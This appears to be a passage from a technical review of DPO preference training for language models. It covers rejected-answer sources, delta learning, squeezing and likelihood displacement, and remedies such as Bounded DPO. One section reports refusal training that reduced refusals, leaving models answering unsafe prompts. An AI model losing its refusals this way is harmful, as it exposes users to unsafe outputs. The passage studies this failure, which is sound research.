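### Smaller models make more useful mistakes

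The students were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each was trained with SFT on 75,752 correct programs written by GPT-4o, then with DPO (β = 0.1) on 24,248 other prompts. GPT-4o also wrote the chosen programs for DPO. These passed their unit tests (automatic checks of what a program does), while the rejected programs failed. For a given student, only the model that wrote the rejected programs changed. It was either a smaller model, the student before SFT, or the student after SFT, which is also the reference policy.

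The table gives the average success rate on 5,000 new problems, with four sampled programs per problem.

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| More SFT, on the chosen programs | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, rejecting the student's programs from after SFT | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, rejecting the student's programs from before SFT | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
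| DPO, rejecting smaller Qwen models' programs | 57.4–58.5 | 61.6–62.6 | 64.7–65.5 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, using the smaller model's answers as the rejected examples worked better than using either kind of self-generated answer. The 7B and 14B students were worse after DPO on their own rejected failures than before it. Even a model with half a billion parameters wrote useful rejected programs for the 72B student, with about 1 percent of the estimated compute. The smaller model didn't have to belong to the same family, since Llama models' programs also worked better than the student's own in all nine coding comparisons.

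The gap is smaller under two other measures of success. The table reports results for programs sampled with some randomness. When the 14B student always took the most probable next token, it solved 63.3 percent of problems after training with its own post-SFT failures as the rejected answers, and 64.3 percent after training with a 3B model's failures. Sampling lowered the first score by 5.1 points and the second by only 1.7. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts was also nearly the same, at 73.7 and 74.0 percent. Training against its own failures therefore seems to have made the student less reliable without making many more problems too hard for it.

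In mathematics, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen solutions, the pattern is weaker. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 14B student scored 83.2 when the rejected answers were a 3B model's mistakes and 81.3 when they were its own mistakes from before SFT. But the 72B student scored 91.8 with its own mistakes, 92.7 with the 32B model's, and slightly below 91.8 with those of the other three smaller Qwen models tested.

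### Gibberish and misplaced programs

Cai and colleagues tested whether the effect grows with the share of rejected programs that come from another model. For each prompt, they drew the rejected program at random from either the 14B student before SFT or a 1B Llama model. The success rate was 59.73 percent when none of the rejected programs came from the Llama model, 61.58 when a quarter did, 62.04 when half did, 62.67 when three quarters did and 63.28 when all did. About half the gain came with the first quarter. Mixing in programs from a 3B Qwen model gave a similar rise, from 59.58 to 62.63 percent. Such regular increases make it unlikely that the advantage was an accident of one training run.

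A second set of experiments altered the smaller models' programs in three ways. The first replaced each rejected program with gibberish of the same length. The second moved the wrong programs to other prompts, renaming each program's main function to match the new prompt and checking that the program still failed a test. The third did the same but also shuffled each program's tokens, which kept the vocabulary but left no working code.

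| Rejected answers | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled programs from other prompts | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Programs from other prompts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Programs for the same prompt | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Except at 7B, rejecting gibberish added almost nothing to SFT on the chosen programs, so having something to reject isn't enough. About half or more of the advantage of real programs over gibberish remained when the rejected programs came from other prompts. The student may be learning to avoid habits that are common in weak programmers' code, since rejecting a program that parses dates can't teach it why a sorting program fails. The gain from shuffled tokens suggests that some of these habits are as simple as word choice. Rejecting a program for the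 same prompt brought a further gain in the three larger students, which may reflect learning from specific mistakes.

Comparing the two tables shows that, at all four sizes, students did better after rejecting gibberish than after rejecting their own post-SFT failures. Gibberish also beat their pre-SFT failures at every size except 72B. This is more surprising, because the order would be reversed if hard negatives taught more.

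### Why a near miss can teach less

Cai and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simplified model of DPO. They give each answer a fixed list of features $\phi(x, y)$, and training adjusts one weight per feature, starting from zero:

$$\pi_v(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(v \cdot \phi(x, y)\big)$$

If the features are the gradient of the answer's log-probability (its score), this is a linear approximation of the network near the start of training. A pair's margin is then $\beta\, v \cdot \delta$, where $\delta = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$. Each training step moves the weights along $\delta$, so any feature the two answers share cancels.

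The example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. The chosen program is `max(xs)`, which returns −1 for the list [−3, −1]. The first feature is 1 if the code picks the maximum and −1 if it picks the minimum. The second is 1 if the code wrongly prevents the result from going below zero. The chosen program therefore has the features (1, 0).

| Rejected answer | Output for [−3, −1] | Features | Chosen minus rejected |
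|---|---|---|---|
| `min(xs)` | −3 | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Text unrelated to the task | None | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Rejecting `min(xs)` pushes the student toward picking the maximum twice as strongly as rejecting unrelated text does. Rejecting the near miss `max(0, max(xs))` doesn't push the student toward the maximum, because the preferred and rejected programs both pick it, but it does discourage the unnecessary floor at zero. A student that confuses maximum and minimum therefore learns more from `min(xs)`, while one whose only fault is adding the floor learns more from the near miss.

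The general version of the model rates a rejected answer by how far it moves the first training step, relative to a baseline answer, in the direction that raises test performance fastest. Cai and colleagues prove that a source of rejected answers with a positive average rating beats the baseline if training is short enough. The error in this guarantee grows with the square of the total step size. The researchers can't observe the ratings directly, so the model shows how near misses could be less useful but doesn't establish that they are.

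Under the same approximation, the student's own failures should make better rejected answers on the first step. The scores of a model's samples average to zero, so if the student solves a problem in 60 percent of its attempts, 0.6 times the average score of its right programs plus 0.4 times that of its wrong ones is zero. Moving away from its wrong programs is therefore the same as moving toward its right ones, which is the direction that raises its success rate on that problem fastest. Yet the 7B and 14B students ended up worse than before DPO. The harm probably arises later, as the rejected programs become outdated, though sampling them at a reduced temperature could also contribute.

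Near misses should be more probable under the reference policy than cruder mistakes, so one test is whether sources whose programs are more probable give worse results. On average, the 14B student after SFT gives each token of its own failed programs a probability of about 92 percent, compared with 68 percent for those of the smallest Qwen model. More probable sources did give worse results for all four students, with correlations of −0.97, −0.87, −0.75 and −0.84 from the smallest student to the largest. But each correlation rests on only five to eight sources, and the student's own programs, at one end of the scale, account for much of the pattern. The 14B student after SFT gives almost equal probability, about 80 percent per token, to failed programs by its earlier self and by the 7B model. Rejecting its earlier self's programs led to a success rate of 59.6 percent, compared with 61.6 percent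 for the 7B model's.

Cai and colleagues then varied the probability of the rejected program while keeping its author fixed. Each source wrote eight programs per prompt. One rule for picking the rejected program favoured improbable ones, another chose at random, and a third favoured probable ones. They kept a prompt only if all three picks passed the same fraction of the tests and had similar lengths. The table shows how the 14B student did afterwards.

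| Author of the rejected programs | Improbable | Random | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| 1.5B model | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| 3B model | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| 7B model | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| 14B student before SFT | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Improbable programs did better than probable ones for all five authors. The difference was largest for the 1.5B model, at 1.26 points, and between 0.45 and 0.63 points for the others. With 5,000 test problems, a difference of half a point could easily be chance, but five differences in the same direction are fairly good evidence of a real effect.

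Probability only partly explains why the student does worse when trained on its own failures. The student's improbable picks and the 0.5B model's probable picks have nearly the same average probability per token, about 70 percent, but training on the student's picks gives a success rate of 59.91 percent, compared with 62.75 percent for the 0.5B model's. The team also examined gradient sizes, final margins and changes in the probability of the chosen programs, but none of these consistently distinguished the smaller models' programs from the student's own.

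### Rejected answers of different quality

Pan and colleagues ran an earlier test on general chat data and concluded that the rejected answer matters relatively little. They started from the same Tülu 3 model they used to compare online DPO with SFT. A reward model ranked five answers, and they always used the best as the chosen answer and each of the other four in turn as the rejected one. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7 before training.

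| Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| High | 19.6 | 33.6 |

When they instead always rejected the worst answer and improved the chosen one from low to best, the scores rose from 15.2 to 20.9 and from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the chosen answer made three to four times as much difference as changing the rejected one. The rejected answer had only a small effect. Rejecting the worst answer was the most useful on both datasets, and rejecting the second-best, which is closest in quality to the best, had no advantage.

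The chat and code results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Changing the rejected answers moved chat scores by 1.7 and 2.9 points, close to the difference of about 3 points for the 14B coding student. But the chat models had more left to learn from the chosen answers. Training raised their scores by up to 24 points, so the rejected answers account for little of the gain. The coding students had already trained on 75,752 of GPT-4o's programs, and more SFT added at most 1.6 points, so whether DPO helped at all could depend on which model wrote the rejected programs.

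Pan and colleagues also tried using the model's own answers as rejected examples. Mixing them in at 10 percent of the UltraFeedback data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the school mathematics score from 80.8 to 82.2. With poor chosen answers, the same change raised the AlpacaEval score only from 25.8 to 27.7. So self-generated rejections can help, at least in small amounts and where the chosen answers are good.

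The score on TruthfulQA, the closest thing to a test of values in this experiment, fell instead. With good chosen answers, mixing in the model's own answers as rejected examples lowered the score from 58.6 to 56.7, and to 56.4 at 20 percent. The drop is small, and repeating common falsehoods is only one kind of dishonesty, but the result shows that changing the rejected answers can improve chat scores without making a model more truthful.

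### Learning from two weak answers

If a model learns from the contrast within a pair, the chosen answer may not have to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* holds that preference training on some pairs improves a model beyond the level of the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model already writes and SFT on it would therefore not help.

The paper's first trial used only the UltraFeedback answers written by models clearly weaker than the ones to be trained. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

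A toy experiment varied only the rejected answers in DPO. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. When the rejected answers had two headings instead, DPO raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to prefer more headings and went far past the number in either answer, as the density ratio formula predicts when β is low. Heading count is stylistic, so the experiment also shows how readily a model exaggerates a difference unrelated to quality.

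The effects on general ability are much smaller than those on headings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3B model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels, so that its own answers were rejected in favour of the weaker model's, lowered the score to 63.2. The labels depended only on which model wrote each answer. These opposite changes are what one would expect from training toward the chosen source, but reversing the labels swaps both the chosen and rejected answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rejected ones.

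A larger test trained Tülu 3 on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, always using the bigger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu 3's results improved as the average gap in rating between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Most comparisons between these pairings also change which model wrote the chosen answers. Among the pairings where the 72B model wrote them, training left Tülu 3 worse than before when the rejected answers came from the 14B or 32B model, but not when they came from a smaller model.

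Delta learning failed for these two pairings, because the student got worse even though the chosen answers were better on average. The hard-negative prediction also failed, since the rejected answers were the closest in quality to the chosen ones. Both the chosen and the rejected answers lost probability during training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests that this is especially harmful when both are much better than the student's own answers, because training then discourages good behaviour.

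The paper also proves that delta learning works in a simple setting, where a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the truth. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and the weaker teacher that supplies the rejected ones. Training can improve the student if

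$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers points along the student's existing errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The student is then right 86 percent of the time and the teachers 67 and 60 percent. The left side is 0.2 × 0.19, or 0.038. If the teachers' errors have nothing to do with the student's, $s$ is close to zero and the student can improve, although both teachers are far worse. In many dimensions, randomly placed errors are nearly unrelated. Training must also stop in time, before the student picks up the teachers' errors. Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors may well be related, and a model that rejects its own answers is certainly not independent of the source it rejects.

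Contrasts can each be informative even when training on several in turn does harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs from several combinations of a weak model and a weaker one. Training on one set of pairs after another left Qwen3 below its starting point, and training on all of them together did worse than training on the best single set. They got better results by training a separate small set of weight changes on each set of pairs and then merging the changes. With three sets of pairs for reasoning, this raised the average score by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single set.

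### Pairs in which the wrong answer wins

In all the coding pairs above, the chosen program was correct. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether mathematics pairs need a correct answer chosen over an incorrect one. They sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, and used them to train its 8-billion-parameter relative. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so the model being trained couldn't identify the chosen answer by its author. They built four versions of the data: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct.

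All four pairings raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1 percent, even the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones did best, at 73.0, and choosing incorrect solutions over other incorrect ones did worst, at 71.9. On science and engineering questions, which the training data didn't cover, rejecting incorrect solutions gave about half a point more than rejecting correct ones, whether the chosen solution was correct (57.26 against 56.72) or incorrect (57.09 against 56.63).

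Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the model learns concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This experiment only weakly supports that inference. In the pairs with two correct solutions, chance alone determined which one was chosen, so the reasoning shouldn't be consistently better on either side. The density ratio between the two sources is therefore 1, and ideal DPO would leave the model unchanged. Any gain from these pairs must come from something other than the contrast, such as a general effect of further training or chance variation in the scores. In the experiment with headings, pairs without a consistent difference had almost no effect.

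A more cautious reading is that some, perhaps most, of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels, and that correctness adds at most about a point. A higher mathematics score alone is therefore no evidence that any recipe for preference pairs has taught a model to prefer right solutions, since the score can rise even when the model learns to prefer wrong ones.

### Near misses against random mistakes

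The clearest experimental support for the hard-negative prediction comes from a model that scores texts instead of writing them. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes training a model to place opinions close together when they take the same stance. A hard negative kept most of an opinion's wording but reversed its stance, and a hard positive kept the stance in new words. On difficult test cases, accuracy was 78.9 percent with only the negatives hard, 74.1 percent with only the positives hard and 79.9 percent with both. The hard negatives were wrong by construction, and because they shared most of the original's wording, the model could not use wording to tell whether the stance was the same.

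In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The model earned a high reward for a wrong final answer in the proper format, with a bonus if the solution scored well with a reward model and a language model judging the reasoning. In one example, the reward model gave such a solution 3.34, slightly more than the 3.21 it gave a correct one, while an ordinary wrong solution got −3.13.

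They then ran DPO on three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, using each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. All three improved when the rejected answers were convincing wrong solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 2 points on average over seven benchmarks. Wrong solutions from ordinary sampling didn't improve the models consistently. But the two kinds of rejected answers differ in more than plausibility, because reinforcement learning had already discouraged the errors these models made in ordinary sampling, while the specially trained model could supply new ones.

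*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different loss, which fits each answer's probability separately to a target set by its reward. Nearly correct negatives raised the average success rate in mathematics by 2.02 points, while clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.52 points. Each condition had only one training run.

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, blame randomly chosen rejected answers for poor results in medicine. They trained three models on questions from the US medical licensing exam, using one of the three wrong options, picked at random, as the rejected answer. Phi-3-mini answered 60 percent of questions exactly right after DPO and 68 percent after SFT. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63 percent after DPO and 77.5 percent after SFT. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the three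 before training, did better with DPO, scoring 64 percent compared with 57 percent after SFT. Tanna and Jindal argue that a weak model can still learn something from a random wrong answer, but that such answers are too easy for a strong model.

Easy negatives may explain why DPO did worse than SFT, but the experiment included only one training run per DPO model and no test of near misses. Exam writers also choose wrong options to tempt students who half know the material, so a random one isn't necessarily easy to reject. The experiment shows that DPO on such pairs can do much worse than SFT, but it doesn't show that easy negatives are the cause.

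The prediction fails most clearly in the coding experiments of Cai and colleagues, where the student's own style appears only in the rejected answers. Training against the student's failed programs may also make the habits they share with its successful programs less likely. In the experiments of Di and colleagues, the chosen answers were the model's own solutions, so training would not have had this effect. This difference could explain why near misses helped in Di's experiments and hurt in Cai's. A test would use the coding students' own correct programs as the chosen answers, instead of GPT-4o's, and check whether their own failures then became useful as rejected answers.

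## Where the probability goes when a model's own answers are pushed down

When training makes a model's own answers less probable, other answers must become more probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. A preference pair identifies only one answer that should gain probability, but the probability can also go to answers that appear in no pair. In some experiments, even the chosen answer has become less probable.

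### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. The chosen response has probability 0.05, the model's habitual answer has 0.60, and a third answer, which does not appear in any pair, has 0.35. The model gives each answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

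The habitual answer is the rejected one. A DPO step is the sum of two steps, one raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and one lowering that of the rejected answer. With a step size of 1, the first changes the logits of the chosen, habitual and third answers by +0.95, −0.60 and −0.35, and the second changes them by +0.05, −0.40 and +0.35. Together they add 1 to the chosen answer's logit, subtract 1 from the habitual answer's and leave the third unchanged.

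| | Chosen | Habitual (rejected) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Raising step alone | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Lowering step alone | 0.055 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

With both steps, the habitual answer loses 0.29 in probability, and half of that goes to a third answer, which nobody judged. The raising step alone, which is what SFT does, leaves the third answer's probability unchanged. Adding the lowering step takes another 0.15 from the habitual answer, and nearly all of it goes to the third answer.

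The third answer gains so much because a lowering step raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely remaining answer gains the most. Repeating the step makes this worse. After three lowering steps in a row, the third answer has a probability of 0.92 and the chosen answer has 0.03, which is less than it started with.

These figures are for one fixed rejected answer. With fresh samples from the unaltered model, the steps that lower each sample's probability would cancel out on average, as shown earlier. The third answer gains when training rejects the same sample repeatedly, or when developers sample at a low temperature, which returns the model's most likely answer nearly every time.

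In this example, the chosen answer eventually becomes the most likely. Three paired steps raise its probability to 0.73 and lower the third answer's to 0.25. This result depends on each answer having its own logit that training can change without affecting the others, which is not the case in a neural network.

### Likely and unlikely rejected answers

This concentration of probability on the most likely remaining answer is called the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model already gave the rejected answer a low probability, which is often the case for answers the model didn't write.

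Suppose another model wrote a fourth answer, and our model gives it a probability of 0.01, leaving 0.34 for the third. One training step that lowers the fourth answer's probability raises the habitual answer from 0.60 to 0.67, while the chosen answer falls from 0.05 to 0.03 and the third from 0.34 to 0.29. The fourth answer's probability could fall by at most 0.01, so most of the habitual answer's gain comes from the chosen and third answers, which training did not reject. Rejecting another model's answer can therefore strengthen our model's existing habit. When the habitual answer is itself rejected, the next most likely answer gains instead.

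If both answers were single tokens, the raising step would offset much of this, as it does in the table. It offsets less when answers are longer, because a language model computes new logits at every token from the text so far. Once the two answers diverge, the raising step acts on tokens that follow the chosen text and the lowering step acts on tokens that follow the rejected text, so the two steps no longer cancel at each position.

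Small Pythia and Qwen models showed the effect during DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers that the models had not written. Paraphrases of the chosen responses and answers to other questions lost probability. The probability moved to the token that was already most likely at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A string of the most likely tokens is not necessarily a good answer, and it is often repetitive.

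Running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO weakened the effect by making the rejected answers probable before DPO pushed them down. After four epochs of DPO, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way won 69 percent of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary pipeline when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60 percent when Claude was.

Self-generated rejections start out probable, so they have this advantage without the extra SFT, but they lose it as training makes them less probable. DPO's weight falls too slowly to prevent this. At β = 0.1, if the chosen answer's probability stays the same, the weight is still 0.12 when the rejected answer has become nearly 500 million times less probable, which makes it as improbable as an answer from another source.

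*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which studies how single training steps change a network's outputs, extends this analysis from DPO to a reinforcement learning method that generates new answers at every iteration. It also defines a score for each token that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

In the coding experiments of Cai and colleagues, student models learned more from rejecting less probable programs, even though the squeezing effect seems to make a model's own answers safer to reject. One possible reason is that the most likely remaining answer was a good one, since every chosen program was correct and already fairly familiar to the students after SFT on programs by the same author.

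### How the chosen answer can fall too

The DPO loss can fall while both the preferred and the rejected answer lose probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination", because the loss doesn't determine how probable either answer should be.

The chosen responses often become less probable on average even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

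The chosen answer can fall because the two answers share parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

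The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both expressions, a coupling called gradient entanglement. It is large when raising the probability of one answer also raises that of the other. Suppose $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$, $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$. The log-probability of the chosen answer then changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected answer by −2.5, so the margin grows by 2 even though both answers become less probable. If the two squared lengths are swapped, both answers become more probable and the margin again grows by 2.

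During training on the Reddit summaries, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose and fell together from step to step. Over the whole run, both tended to rise in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and fall in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and the models went through SFT on the preferred tokens before DPO. When OLMo-1B was trained with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

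How a model computes logits explains where the probability goes. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for every token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding. If the token vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction.

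For example, let the first coordinate of a token's vector stand for agreement and the second for reference to time. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never", a stronger denial, is (−1.5, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1). One step in this direction changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "Yes" rises because moving from a strong denial toward a milder one is also a move toward agreement. If the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Never" started at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they end at about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.01.

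For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen answer and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient formula's condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall, but with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, the researchers trained three models with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with different scores for each group. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits between the two answers nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted these changes. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than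 the chosen one.

Pairs written by a single model avoid the density chasm because the chosen answer can't be identified by its style, but the similarity between the two answers makes displacement more likely.

### Refusal training that taught compliance

The most worrying evidence comes from training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of them. The model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model then labelled both answers as refusals or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred answer.

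In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Some prompts that the model had refused both times before training now got a harmful answer.

No pair favoured a harmful answer over a refusal, so the labels didn't cause the fall in refusals. The results were similar when ties were broken at random. Ideal DPO would learn nothing from pairs of refusals with random winners, as with the pairs of correct solutions in the mathematics experiment. The remaining mixed pairs, which favoured a refusal over a harmful answer, should have raised the refusal rate according to the theory of the optimum, but the rate fell.

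When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs where both answers were refusals, or only on pairs where neither was, refusal rates dropped much as they did with the full dataset. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers also raised refusal rates, but by less than filtering did.

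Training on answers from a varied set of other models, labelled by people, caused no displacement either. That comparison changes both the source of the answers and the labels, so it doesn't show that using other models' answers is enough to prevent displacement. The main experiment also trained two fairly small models solely for refusal. Preference training on general chat data has usually improved models, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement in that setting may often be benign.

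### Limiting the push

Several remedies weaken the effect of the rejected answer. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, put a limit on how much lowering it can reduce the loss. Where DPO uses the trained model's probability for the rejected answer, their method, Bounded DPO, uses a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1 - \lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

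At λ = 0.5, the mixture always gives the rejected answer at least half of its original probability. If that was 0.60, the mixture still gives the answer 0.30 even when the trained model never produces it, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that with a single pair, and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least half of its original probability. This is a tight limit for a long answer, whose log-probability can easily shift by tens of nats.

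They also found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers fell steadily during DPO in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, so answers outside the pairs gained probability. With Bounded DPO, the combined probability stayed high. The table compares benchmark scores after training, including those of a variant that adds a penalty when the chosen answer falls below its original probability.

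| Training | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus an SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO plus a penalty | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO scores highest in every column, 1.6 to 2.5 points above DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and neither benchmark measures honesty or safety.

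*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with rejected samples that training reuses. When a training step lowers an answer's probability, the size of the step on that answer's own logit is one minus the probability. The size is 0.40 when the probability is 0.60, and 0.999 when it is 0.001. Each step makes the answer less probable, so the next step is at least as strong.

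Whether training settles down depends on the ratio ρ between the total weight of the negative samples and that of the positive ones. Let $m_+$ be the average of some feature among the positive samples and $m_-$ its average among the negative ones. For ρ below 1, the resting point is

$$m^* = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

Suppose 80 percent of the positive samples and 50 percent of the negative ones are honest. At ρ = 0.25, training settles at 90 percent honest. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives an impossible 110 percent, so the model keeps moving toward 100 percent honest without settling. Training also never settles at ρ = 1 if the positive and negative averages differ, and above 1 no resting point is stable. DPO corresponds to ρ = 1 because it gives the two answers in a pair equal weight. However, the theory assumes fixed weights, and DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows.

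Huo and colleagues leave a negative sample's weight unchanged while the current model still assigns the sample a reasonably high probability. Once that probability drops below a threshold, the weight falls exponentially with the sample's negative log-probability. With this weighting, if training keeps rejecting a single answer, the answer's probability decays polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially. In controlled tests, they also found that moving somewhat beyond the positive samples can improve reward on new data, so removing negative samples would give up that benefit.

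A third approach rescales the two gradients. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* shows that many preference losses move the model in the same two directions and differ only in how much weight they give to each. In the earlier example, the squared lengths were 1 and 4 and the product was 1.5. If the rejected answer's gradient gets half the weight of the chosen one's, the chosen answer changes by 1 − 0.75, or +0.25, and the rejected one by 1.5 − 2, or −0.5. Any relative weight between 0.375 and 0.667 raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. Such a range exists whenever the product is positive and the two gradients aren't parallel.

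The paper calls its version of this condition the disentanglement band. Its method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights during training to stay within the band, and can be added to an existing loss. The paper reports that the method better preserved the probability of chosen answers while the probability of rejected ones fell, and that benchmark results improved in several settings.

Vision-language models have similar trouble with easy negatives. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the squeezing effect to rejected answers whose gradient stays large even though the loss on the pair is already small. To address this, *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a constrained round of SFT to smooth the model, then a preference stage designed to be more stable.

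All these methods control how hard training pushes against the rejected answer, but none specifies which answer outside the pair should replace it. A stronger "teacher" model can supply that information by scoring every token the model being trained, the "student", might write. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which the student writes answers and the teacher scores each token. A token's score is its log-probability under the teacher minus that under the student. Tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student gain probability, and the others lose it.

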